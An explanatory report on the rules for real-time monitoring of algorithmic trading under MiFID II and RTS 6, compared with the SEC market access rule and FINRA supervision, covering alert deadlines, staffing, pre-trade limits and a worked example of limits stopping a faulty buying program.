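# Real-time monitoring duties for algorithmic trading under MiFID II and the SEC market access rule

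## How trading firms run many algorithms, and the rules that govern them

Algorithmic trading means buying and selling financial instruments through programs that decide at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, wrote in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without such programs is now an exception. A large bank or trading firm runs many of them at once, often on several exchanges and for clients as well as itself. Since 2010, lawmakers and regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK have made these firms responsible for controlling what their programs send to market.

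### The life of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares in a company. The decision may have come from a portfolio manager or from an investment-decision algorithm, a program that determines what to buy or sell. The fund's trader sends a broker a parent order for all 200,000 shares. If the broker placed the whole order on an exchange at once, the price would probably jump before the fund had bought much. So the trader picks an execution algorithm, which breaks the parent order into child orders and spreads them over the day.

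A common choice is an algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the total number of shares traded. To stay near that average, the algorithm matches its buying to the market's usual pattern of volume through the day. If 3% of a day's volume normally trades between 10:00 and 10:15, it tries to buy 3% of the parent order in that time, or 6,000 shares, perhaps as 20 child orders of 300 each.

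A router then picks a trading venue for each child order. Before the order leaves the firm, a pre-trade control checks details such as its price and size, and either lets it through or blocks it. At the venue, a matching engine pairs the order with an opposing one or leaves it in the order book. The execution algorithm receives a report of each purchase and recalculates how much remains to buy.

People have most control at the top of this chain. The trader can shrink the parent order, put a price limit on it or refuse to send it. While the algorithm is running, the trader can pause it, change its settings or cancel the rest of the order. Nobody approves the child orders. With 500 parent orders on the same schedule, a desk would send 10,000 child orders in that quarter of an hour, about 11 a second, so only automatic checks can stop one before it reaches the market. Once a child order has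 traded, the firm cannot cancel it and must either trade out of the position or ask the venue to undo the trade.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, sets detailed rules for trading firms in the EU and requires human involvement at a few lower-level points. For example, after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

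Under ESMA's reading of MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a program sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a trader approves the order before submission. Trading falls outside the definition only if the program merely points out an opportunity and no algorithm is used in the execution. FIA (2022), a trade association for the futures industry, takes a less strict view. It mapped the routes by which orders reach a venue and classed several as non-algorithmic because a person at the client or the broker stood between the algorithm and the venue. The directive's definition includes the phrase "limited or no human intervention", which leaves some room for the industry's reading, and ESMA describes the briefing that sets out its view as a nonbinding tool. But ESMA's view fits the risk better, since a trader who approves a long run of computer-chosen prices may not be examining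 any of them closely.

In ESMA's view, the definition of algorithmic trading covers smart order routers that determine other parameters of the order as well as the venue, but not simple routers that only choose the venue.

### What counts as one algorithm

RTS 6 treats investment-decision and execution algorithms differently because they can do different kinds of damage. An investment-decision algorithm that chooses badly mostly hurts its owner, at least when people execute the trades by hand, and the testing rules exempt it only on that condition. An execution algorithm acts on the market directly and can disrupt it even when the investment decision was sound. The distinction is less clear at firms that quote prices all day, where a single program may both decide what to trade and send the order, without a parent order.

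ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that autonomously determines one or more parameters of an order. A strategy is a set of decision logic that runs through one or more algorithms and pursues a defined objective, such as market making or arbitrage. ESMA warns that without a shared definition of a strategy, firms may lump many instruments and venues into one strategy or claim to run thousands of strategies. The number of algorithms a person is said to supervise can therefore depend heavily on who counts them.

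RTS 6 requires firms to assign people to oversee their algorithms. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Each algorithm or strategy has a trader in charge, and a risk function that does not report to that trader monitors the same activity. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the systems. They must also either have constant contact with those who can use the kill functionality, which cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once, or be able to use it themselves. The firm must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, because otherwise it cannot cancel one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest.

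### The firms along the way

*Broker-dealer* is the American term for a firm that trades on behalf of clients (as a broker) and on its own account (as a dealer). The term in EU and UK law is *investment firm*, and the algorithmic trading rules also apply to banks when they provide investment services. A *principal trading firm* trades only its own money and has no clients. Some of these firms do not need authorisation as investment firms in the EU, but the main algorithmic trading duties still apply to them if they are members of an exchange.

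Many traders are not members of the exchange. They reach it through *direct electronic access*, which lets a client send orders to a venue under its broker's trading code. The orders pass through the broker's systems in direct market access but bypass them in sponsored access. Under RTS 6, the broker remains responsible for the trading in both cases. The client's orders must always pass pre-trade controls that the broker sets, separate from any the client runs, and the limits for sponsored access must be as strict as those for direct market access.

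A broker's client may pass its market access on to its own clients. The broker must then be able to tell those clients' order flows apart, but it doesn't need to know who they are. According to ESMA, a client that is an authorised firm is responsible for its own compliance alongside the broker, but if the client is not authorised, only the broker is responsible.

The last party is the *clearing member*, which guarantees its clients' trades at the clearing house and must pay if a client cannot. RTS 6 requires investment firms that clear for others to set trading and position limits for those clients and to monitor their positions as close to real time as possible. A clearing member often learns of a trade only after it has happened, so its limits are better suited to containing losses than preventing them.

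### Why the rules came

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% on the day fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced this "flash crash" to an execution algorithm that was working as its user had configured it.

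A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even as the market was running out of buyers who would hold the contracts. The fall in futures spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the slide.

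A single algorithm does not fully explain what happened that day. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sham sell orders that had added to the selling pressure, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Still, the feedback between volume and selling shows how an algorithm can do harm without a coding error.

The SEC was also worried about brokers that let clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's code with no pre-trade check. A faulty program at the client could then run up obligations that the broker had not foreseen but had to honour. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that this "naked" access carried 38% of US share trading. In January 2010, four months before the flash crash, the SEC proposed to end the practice, so the crash did not prompt its market access rule, though it surely made adoption easier.

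European lawmakers were already revising the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. Article 17 of the new version, MiFID II, sets the duties of firms that trade by algorithm but does not state its purpose. A 2012 UK government study of the draft inferred that purpose from a neighbouring article on exchanges, which required that algorithmic systems "cannot create or contribute to disorderly trading conditions". The European Commission later described RTS 6, which adds detail to Article 17, as a response to risks from the increased use of technology in trading.

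The main dates run as follows:

- **November 2010:** the SEC adopts the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires broker-dealers with market access to control its risks.
- **August 2012:** Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer already subject to that rule, loses more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.
- **May 2014:** the EU adopts MiFID II.
- **July 2016:** the Commission adopts RTS 6.
- **January 2018:** MiFID II and RTS 6 begin to apply.
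- **December 2020:** the UK's transition out of the EU ends, and RTS 6 stays in UK law.

### Who regulates whom

In the United States, the regulator depends on the product. The SEC regulates shares, share options and the broker-dealers that trade them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body under SEC oversight, inspects its member broker-dealers and writes conduct rules for them. The CFTC regulates futures and most swaps. It proposed detailed duties for algorithmic traders in 2015, withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted principles for the exchanges instead, which is why exchange rulebooks matter so much for futures.

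In the EU, national authorities such as the Dutch AFM and Italy's Consob supervise trading firms. ESMA drafts technical standards and tries to make national supervision consistent, which was the purpose of its 2026 briefing.

In the UK, a firm's type determines who regulates it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates trading venues and the market conduct of all investment firms, and it is the only regulator for most principal trading firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The PRA consulted in 2016 on its own requirements for algorithmic trading, so a big bank's London trading desk now answers to both regulators.

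### Where the texts stand in late 2026

RTS 6 still binds firms in the UK, and the copy on the UK's legislation website cites individual articles of the EU directive. *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the FCA has assessed a sample of principal trading firms against RTS 6.

The UK changes now under way concern two companion texts, RTS 7 and RTS 8. RTS 7 governs the resilience of trading venues. RTS 8 requires algorithmic firms that pursue market-making strategies to sign agreements with venues, and requires venues to run market-making schemes. In July 2026 the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposed to revoke RTS 8 and to move RTS 7 into a new chapter of the FCA Handbook, MAR 16, with new guidance on how venues should handle outages. The FCA argues that firms make markets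 for commercial reasons anyway, and that RTS 8's exemptions for extreme volatility suspend the obligation just when liquidity is scarce.

Comments closed on 16 October, and the FCA aims to publish final rules in the first half of 2027. Until then both texts remain in force. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the package, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026), does not list RTS 6 among the affected texts. The FCA also says its outage proposals are not meant to set new standards for trading firms' systems.

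The EU rules are less settled. An amending directive has already changed MiFID II once, and member states had to write it into national law by 29 September 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. That same year, ESMA proposed a recast of the EU's RTS 7 with new requirements on circuit breakers, the mechanisms that halt trading after sharp price moves.

A larger change began in December 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package on market integration. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the proposal would move provisions from MiFID II into the companion regulation, MiFIR, which applies directly in every member state. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for member states, describes these provisions as rules for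 authorising and operating trading venues. The six trading topics it raises for debate do not include trading firms' duties under Article 17.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 9 October 2026, according to its *Savings and investments union* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reported that this position would make ESMA the supervisor of the most significant cross-border venues. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the final text will determine which provisions move. For now, trading firms in the EU remain subject to Article 17 and RTS 6.

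## What real-time monitoring means under MiFID II

Real-time monitoring means watching live trading for signs of disorder, early enough for someone to step in. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires it of investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm's software must raise an alert within five seconds, but the article sets no deadline for staff to act on it and no limit on how many algorithms one person may watch.

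In the UK version of RTS 6 in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the text of Article 16 is still the one dated 1 January 2021. The article on annual self-assessment has a newer version, from October 2025, which mainly replaces references to EU law with ones to UK law.

### What the firm must watch

The duty covers all algorithmic trading under the firm's trading code, which venues use to identify the member behind an order. Clients with direct electronic access, including sponsored access, trade under the same code, so the firm must monitor their algorithms as well as its own. The firm can't leave this monitoring to the client, because Article 20 requires the firm's monitoring to be separate from the client's.

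Staff must monitor a firm's algorithmic trading in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders to trading venues, even late at night. Firms that trade across several markets, asset classes or products must also monitor across them. An algorithm that sells shares heavily on one exchange can disturb the futures on another, and staff who see only one market would miss the connection.

Staff must look for signs of disorderly trading, which RTS 6 does not define. ESMA's *Regulatory technical standards on MiFID II/MiFIR* (2014), the December consultation draft, defined the term. In FIA's *Complete Proposed Amendments to RTS* (2015), a copy of the draft marked up by three trade associations, the examples of disorder include disrupted price formation and multiple erroneous orders. According to ESMA's final report on the consultation, *Draft Regulatory and Implementing Technical Standards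 MiFID II/MiFIR* (2015), ESMA dropped the definition because the drafts for firms and for venues did not match. Some respondents had also pointed out that firms use the term for market events, while venues use it for IT or operational problems. In practice, each firm has to decide which patterns should trigger an alert.

### Who does the watching

The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time. The risk function can be the firm's risk management function or an independent one created for the purpose, and it must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. A risk manager who only reads a summary at the end of the day does not meet the requirement.

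It makes sense for both the trader and a risk manager to monitor an algorithm, because the trader knows best how it should behave but may be slow to stop it when it is making money. A risk manager has less reason to let it run, though they probably also know less about what is normal for it.

Monitoring staff must respond to problems in a timely manner and "initiate" remedial action where necessary. ESMA chose that verb after respondents asked whether staff had to take the action themselves or only make sure it happened. It explained that staff need not solve the problem themselves. A risk manager who sees a runaway algorithm can therefore comply by quickly reaching someone who can stop it.

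The firm's monitoring staff must also be accessible at all times to the regulator, the relevant venues, and any broker, clearing member or clearing house it uses. An exchange that sees a member flooding its order book, for example, needs to reach someone who understands the algorithm. The firm needs contact procedures for outside trading hours, and it must periodically test its communication channels so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

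### Five seconds for the alert, no deadline for the response

A firm's monitoring systems must have real-time alerts that help staff spot unexpected trading by an algorithm. The systems must also raise an alert when an algorithm or a client's order triggers a venue's circuit breaker. All these alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Under the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of RTS 6, breaches of the firm's own pre-trade limits should also trigger alerts. Alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows, so five seconds is the outer limit.

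The standard for how quickly people must respond is much looser. The firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. A European Commission recital qualifies this by allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. A firm could presumably defend a slow response in part by arguing that a faster one would have cost too much.

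The gap matters because most of the harm can happen after the alert. The desk with 500 parent orders in the earlier example sends about 11 child orders a second. If its software went wrong but kept up that pace, it would send about 55 faulty orders before the alert was due. If the trader then took two minutes to work out what was happening and stop it, the software would send about 1,300 more. Because an alert doesn't block orders, only the firm's automatic limits could keep faulty orders from reaching the market during those two minutes.

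It can also be unclear when the five seconds begin. A single order at an absurd price is an obvious event. But if an algorithm sends many small orders that are harmful only in total, the event is arguably the moment when the total crosses a threshold the firm has chosen. A firm that sets a high threshold could meet the deadline every time and still detect problems late.

ESMA deliberately set no deadline for responding to an alert. It states in its final report that a firm does not have to resolve an alert within the five-second period. When discussing the corresponding rule for trading venues, ESMA explains that a remedy may require human involvement.

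That explains why nobody has to fix a problem within five seconds, but not why there is no deadline for fixing it. One plausible reason is that no single deadline would suit both a trader who can simply switch off an algorithm and one who must also unwind a large position. A short deadline might also push firms to shut down automatically at every alert, and a sudden withdrawal can also disturb the market.

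### How industry objections changed the text

ESMA's first version of the duty, in its *Discussion Paper MiFID II/MiFIR* (May 2014), called for real-time alerts but set no time limit for them. It proposed that an independent risk control function could do the monitoring, but the trader in charge of the algorithm could not. The December draft added a five-second limit and required the trader to monitor alongside the independent function.

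FIA, FIA Europe and FIA EPTA jointly answered ESMA's *Reply form for the Consultation Paper on MiFID II / MiFIR* (2014). They described FIA Europe as representing some 175 firms, including banks, brokers and exchanges, and FIA EPTA as a group of 25 EU-based firms that traded their own capital. Their general complaint was about cost. FIA EPTA (2015) warned that very prescriptive duties would heavily burden small and medium firms and drive some out of the market, leaving fewer firms willing to buy and sell. The associations' members would have borne these costs, which the summary does not quantify.

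The associations wanted firms to monitor in real time "or as near to real time as is practical". Other respondents thought real-time monitoring excessive and preferred "timely controls". ESMA adopted neither wording and kept the five-second limit for any firm engaged in algorithmic trading, but clarified that it applied to generating the alert. The requirements for the part of the job that depends on people are worded as loosely as the industry's proposals.

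The associations accepted that someone other than the trader should monitor the trading, but they objected to the word "independent", which they feared would force small firms to set up a stand-alone risk department. ESMA kept the requirement because it wanted to separate the trading desk from the functions that support it. The adopted text addresses much of the associations' concern, because independence depends on reporting lines and the ability to challenge the trader, and a third party may do the monitoring.

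ESMA kept its position on two smaller points despite objections. One group of respondents opposed real-time alerts for circuit breakers, but ESMA wanted firms to be able to identify the client or algorithm that might be contributing to the disorder. The associations argued that a firm's staff should have to give information to regulators but not to private third parties. The adopted article still gives brokers, clearing members and clearing houses access to monitoring staff.

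### Three things that are not real-time monitoring

RTS 6 also requires firms to run market-abuse surveillance and post-trade controls, and trading venues do their own monitoring. The duties overlap but differ in purpose and timing.

| Duty | What it looks for | Who does it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitoring (RTS 6, Article 16) | Disorderly trading | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | Alert within five seconds, action as soon as possible |
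| Market-abuse surveillance (RTS 6, Article 13) | Market manipulation | An automated system, with follow-up by staff | Alert by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process has manual steps |
| Post-trade controls (RTS 6, Article 17) | Excessive risk and mismatched records | The traders responsible and the risk control function | Continuous |
| Venue monitoring (RTS 7, Articles 12 and 13) | Strain on the venue's systems and threatening order flows | The venue | Alert within five seconds, action as soon as reasonably possible |

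Market-abuse surveillance can wait until the next day because manipulation is often visible only in hindsight. A sham order, which a trader places to mislead others and intends to cancel, may look ordinary when it arrives. The surveillance system must therefore be able to replay and analyse past orders. Staff take suspicious cases to the compliance function, which decides whether to report them to the regulator. But someone must stop a runaway algorithm immediately, whether or not anyone meant to break the law.

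Post-trade controls are different from real-time monitoring, though the two are easy to confuse because both run all day and the same people are responsible for them. Post-trade controls deal with the firm's exposure, meaning what it could lose on its positions and on the parties it trades with. An algorithm that rapidly buys and sells the same share can disturb the market while the firm's position stays close to zero. An algorithm can also build up a position that the firm cannot afford without disturbing the market.

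Article 17 also requires firms to compare their own trading logs with records from venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time if those parties supply the data in real time. This guards against errors in a firm's own records, which monitoring alone might miss because the firm's screens may look normal while its actual trading does not. The three associations feared that constant comparison would produce "more noise than signal". ESMA does not oblige venues to supply such copies of a firm's trading data, but it expects firms to use them where they exist.

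The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, sets a separate five-second limit for venues. They must track how much of their message capacity is in use, how many messages their systems reject and how long their systems take to respond. They must also monitor the orders of each member and of all members together. But a venue sees only the orders that reach it. If an algorithm spreads its orders over ten venues, the firm may be the only one that can see the whole pattern, so it cannot rely on the venues to monitor for it.

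### How many staff are enough

Article 3 requires a firm to employ "a sufficient number of staff" with the skills to manage its systems and algorithms. Those staff need enough technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the firm's trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm specifies the necessary skills, which recruits may acquire through training. It must keep everyone's skills up to date and evaluate them regularly.

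Risk and compliance staff must also know enough about algorithmic trading to follow up automatic alerts, and have enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm causes disorder or raises suspicions of market abuse. Without that authority, this second layer of monitoring would be of little use, because a junior risk analyst who spots a problem may not dare to interrupt a senior trader on a profitable day.

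Article 2 requires compliance staff to have only a general understanding of the algorithms, and they are not one of the two parties that must monitor trading in real time. However, they must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge, and must be able at all times to reach the person responsible for each algorithm. A firm that outsources compliance must give the provider the same access to information as its own staff would have.

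None of these articles sets a supervision ratio, meaning the number of algorithms one person is responsible for at a given moment. RTS 6 does set other figures, including the five-second limit and a requirement that firms stress-test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

Under a test in the 2014 draft, firms would have had to start, run and stop at least as many algorithms in parallel as they had used on their busiest day in the past six months. A group of market participants objected that message volume was a better measure, and ESMA agreed. They were surely right about testing the capacity of computers, but the number of algorithms is a better measure of the load on a person, who has to know what each one should be doing.

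The number of staff that counts as sufficient therefore depends on the firm. Article 1 ties a firm's governance to the "nature, scale and complexity" of its business, and Article 3 applies the same test to training. The phrase does not appear beside "sufficient number", but it is hard to see how else to judge sufficiency. Two market makers with 50 algorithms each might reasonably need different numbers of staff if one trades a few liquid shares and the other trades options on hundreds of companies. A fixed ratio of staff to algorithms would require the same number at both firms. It would also require an agreed way to count algorithms, and firms do not yet have one.

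The firm is the first to judge whether its monitoring is adequate. Each year, its risk management function must write a report on the firm's algorithms, governance and compliance. Internal audit checks the report if the firm has such a function, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The annual stress tests must also show that the monitoring arrangements can withstand heavier order flow. A firm could use these tests to check whether its staff can keep up with an increase in alerts, though RTS 6 sets no standard for this. A regulator can disagree with the firm's conclusion, but would have to argue from the circumstances because there is no numerical threshold.

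### Hard cases

RTS 6 does not forbid putting one trader in charge of 300 strategies, and the law does not establish whether a person can follow that many. If each strategy raised one alert in an eight-hour day, the trader would receive one every 96 seconds on average, and a sharp market move could set off dozens at once. A regulator who thought this unsafe would have to show that the firm had too few staff or responded too slowly. Unanswered alerts would be much better evidence of this than the number of strategies, which may only reflect how the firm counts them.

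Hiring a second trader would solve only part of the problem, because the risk function has to watch the same 300 strategies. The monitoring duty also continues while the trader is at lunch, so someone else must take over or the strategies must stop. The recitals call for arrangements that reduce a firm's dependence on any single person, and a firm in which only one trader understands 300 strategies would struggle to meet that aim.

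Article 16 requires the trader in charge to monitor, but it does not require anyone to sit in a particular place. A Paris firm whose algorithms trade on a European venue late into the evening can have colleagues in Chicago take over the monitoring at six o'clock Paris time only if responsibility for the trading moves to Chicago too. If the Paris trader remains formally in charge but stops monitoring for the night, the firm has lost one of its two sources of monitoring.

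The Chicago trader also needs to know the strategies well enough to recognise odd behaviour, and someone independent must be on duty to monitor risk. The handover should include updating the contact details that the venue and the regulator hold, so that urgent calls don't go to the Paris office when nobody is there.

Article 16 expressly lets a third party carry out the independent risk monitoring, but the third party must still be able to challenge the trader within the firm's governance framework. A contractor who may only email the trading desk would probably not meet this requirement. The article does not expressly allow the trader's own monitoring to be outsourced, and the natural reading is that the trader in charge must do it personally.

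Brokers have some extra leeway in monitoring their clients. They may use monitoring provided by a third party or the venue, but they remain responsible for whether it works, and only they may set or change its parameters. A broker that accepts a vendor's default alert settings without examining them has arguably let the vendor make a decision that the rule reserves to the broker.

The last case is a program that monitors the other programs. Firms already need software to generate alerts, because nobody could read thousands of orders as they go out. Software may also act without waiting for a person, as some pre-trade controls must. The difficulty arises when a firm wants the program to replace the trader or the risk function as a monitor. Article 13 requires an automated system to monitor orders for market abuse, but Article 16 assigns monitoring to the trader and the risk function, refers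 to "staff members in charge", and describes alerts as a means to assist them. A firm that relied on software alone for this monitoring would not comply, however good the software was.

Between those extremes, the rule gives less guidance. A program might sort 300 alerts and show a person only the five that look serious. That seems lawful, and it may well produce better monitoring than showing staff so many alerts that they learn to ignore them. But the person then relies on the program to have sorted the other 295 correctly. Article 13 requires a yearly review of whether the market-abuse system produces too many false alarms or misses too much, but Article 16 has no such clause for real-time alerts. The firm's general self-assessment should cover the sorting program, though the firm largely decides how closely to examine it.

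## Pre-trade limits and the SEC market access rule

Pre-trade controls can stop a bad order, and they work as fast as the programs they check. US securities law relies on them more heavily than European law does. The SEC's market access rule requires broker-dealers to block bad orders automatically but includes little about who should watch the trading, while RTS 6 requires both automatic blocks and monitoring.

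### The market access rule, clause by clause

Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) takes up about two pages of the Code of Federal Regulations. The SEC explained its reasoning in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release in which it adopted the rule and responded to 47 comment letters.

The rule applies to broker-dealers with market access, which paragraph (a) defines as the ability to trade securities as a member of an exchange or as a subscriber to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. The definition covers the firm's own trading as well as its clients'. Some commenters objected to including the firm's own trading, since the obvious danger was clients sending orders with no check at all. The SEC answered that a computer malfunction or a typing error can happen whether a firm is trading for itself or for clients.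 It estimated that about 1,375 broker-dealers would have to comply.

Under paragraph (b), a firm must maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access. The SEC wanted to allow for differences between firms, because a broker with only retail customers may need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. Under this standard, a firm with weak controls can be in violation before anything goes wrong, while a bad order that reaches the market isn't automatically a violation.

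Paragraph (c)(1) limits the firm's financial exposure. The firm must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it must also set finer limits, for example by sector or security. Orders count against the threshold when the firm enters them, because a fast program could build up a large exposure before its executed trades were counted. Since some strategies cancel most of their orders and would reach such a limit early, the SEC lets firms discount open orders based on how likely they are to trade, as long as they keep checking the model they use.

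The threshold must hold across all venues combined. In the SEC's example, a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five venues. The broker may split the limit into $200,000 at each venue, but then the customer can't use the unused part of one venue's limit at another.

The same paragraph requires the firm to block erroneous orders by rejecting those whose price or size falls outside set parameters, either individually or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. In one SEC example, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Duplicates are harder to identify because a client may intend to send the same order twice, and commenters warned that filters would reject legitimate orders. The SEC kept the requirement but told firms to take each customer's trading pattern into account.

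Paragraph (c)(2) requires regulatory controls that stop orders that would break rules a firm must satisfy before entering an order, such as trading halts and some restrictions on short selling. The controls must also stop orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring live monitoring, but the SEC explains that staff do not have to check the trades for fraud or manipulation immediately, only in a timely fashion.

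Paragraph (d) puts these controls under the broker-dealer's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had simply relied on clients' assurances that they had their own controls, which in the SEC's view left the clients to police themselves. A broker may use software from an independent vendor or an exchange, but it must check that the software works, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. It may also hand certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a client that is a registered broker-dealer and knows the end customer better. It can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls.

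Paragraph (e) requires the firm to review its controls regularly, with a documented review at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted the chief risk officer or chief compliance officer to certify instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer, partly because it hoped the certification would make business and compliance staff work together. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for member firms, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification.

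### Prevention comes first

SEC staff read the duty to block orders strictly. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views rather than the Commission's, says that systems do not comply if they let a bad order through and immediately try to cancel it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives.

The staff allow a person to do the check only when no electronic system handles the order before it trades. Their example is a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. Once anyone enters the order into a trading system, the check must be automatic.

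The market access rule has no counterpart to Article 16 of RTS 6. It doesn't assign live monitoring to a trader or a risk manager, set a time limit for alerts or require a sufficient number of staff. However, the SEC expects a broker's staff to be able to monitor the controls in real time, and it suggests early warnings when trading approaches a threshold. Monitoring under the US rule therefore focuses more on whether the limits are working than on how the algorithms are affecting the market, which is the focus of Article 16.

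### How FINRA adds supervision

FINRA's rules account for much of the human supervision of algorithms in the United States. Its members have a general duty to supervise their trading, and FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, a 2015 notice, suggests how to supervise algorithms. FINRA drew the advice largely from its examinations and investigations. The practices are suggestions, and a firm that adopts them all may still fall short of its legal obligations.

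Several of FINRA's recommendations resemble duties in RTS 6. FINRA suggests that firms start a new strategy in a small pilot, watch it in real time when they deploy new code, and make sure they can disable it in a few steps. Firms should have alerts that quickly show when an algorithm is producing unintended results. They should also keep a short description of each strategy so that supervisors can understand its purpose without reading the code. FINRA recommends that firms periodically review whether they have enough qualified people to conduct surveillance and answer regulators' questions, but it does not specify a staffing ratio.

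A FINRA rule approved by the SEC (2016) also requires people to register with FINRA as Securities Traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work from day to day. They must pass an exam and meet the same continuing education requirements as other traders. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer directs the team that builds it, both must register, but a junior developer on the team normally does not have to.

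FINRA argued that developers who know securities rules better could prevent some problems, such as excessive message traffic and inadequate risk controls. That seems plausible for mistakes caused by not knowing the rules, but an exam is unlikely to prevent ordinary coding errors.

The registration requirement extends to the person who monitors or reviews an algorithm's performance, even if the firm bought the algorithm off the shelf and did not modify it. A US firm therefore needs a qualified person to oversee each algorithm, but the SEC's order does not set a deadline for responding to a problem or limit how many algorithms one person may oversee.

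### The limits in RTS 6

In the EU and the UK, Article 8 of RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. The limits cover the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions and the number of venues. The European Commission explains in a recital that these limits should be cautious and that firms should monitor a new algorithm more intensively.

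Article 15 applies to live trading. It requires four controls on orders for all financial instruments:

- **Price collars** block or cancel orders outside a set price range, both one by one and over a period of time.
- **Maximum order values** stop orders worth an uncommonly large amount of money.
- **Maximum order volumes** stop orders for an uncommonly large number of shares or contracts.
- **Maximum message limits** prevent a firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations.

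Firms must also have execution throttles, which switch the system off after a set number of executions until a designated staff member re-enables it. A throttle can catch a strategy that repeats itself even if no single order looks wrong.

Firms must also set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital, trading strategy, risk tolerance, length of experience with algorithmic trading and reliance on outside vendors. They must adjust these limits as prices and liquidity change. Neither RTS 6 nor the US rule specifies a figure for any limit.

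The two lists differ a little. The US rule expressly covers duplicate orders, while Article 15 expressly covers message limits and throttles. Article 15 also allows a price collar to "block or cancel" an order. On its own, that wording might permit cancelling an order after entry, which SEC staff reject, but a recital calls for pre-trade controls to run before the firm submits the order.

### A worked example

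Suppose a firm has a program that buys a stock trading at $50. A faulty update gives its first order the wrong price and its second the wrong size. After that, its orders have normal prices and sizes, but the program no longer records its purchases, so it keeps buying. Assume that every order that reaches the market trades immediately at $50 and counts as one execution of the strategy.

| Control and setting | What the program does | Shares bought when the control fires |
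|---|---|---|
| Price collar: within 5% of the last price | Bids $500 a share for 100 shares | None |
| Maximum order value of $250,000 and maximum volume of 10,000 shares | Bids $50 a share for 40,000 shares | None |
| Message limit: 50 a second | Sends orders for 200 shares at a rate of 100 a second | $500,000 worth, after half a second |
| Throttle: 600 executions | Continues at 50 orders a second | $6 million worth, after about 12 seconds |
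| Capital threshold for the strategy: $10 million | Resumes buying after a staff member re-enables it | $10 million worth, about 8 seconds after the restart |

The first two bad orders cost nothing. The order for 40,000 shares is worth $2 million, so it exceeds both the value limit and the volume limit. The volume limit matters more for cheap shares, because an order for 40,000 shares at $2 is worth only $80,000 and would be within the value limit.

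The later orders are harder to catch because each is worth only $10,000 and looks normal. The message limit only halves the flow of orders. If it also triggers an alert, the alert is due five seconds later, when the firm has bought about $3 million worth of shares. The throttle stops the program at $6 million, probably before anyone has understood the alert. A staff member then assumes the problem was a brief burst of market data and re-enables the program. It buys another $4 million worth before the capital threshold blocks further orders.

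The firm ends up with 200,000 unwanted shares. If the price falls by 3% while it sells them, it loses $300,000. Without these limits, the program would have sent 100 orders a second. If a trader had taken two minutes to stop it, the firm would have held $120 million of shares.

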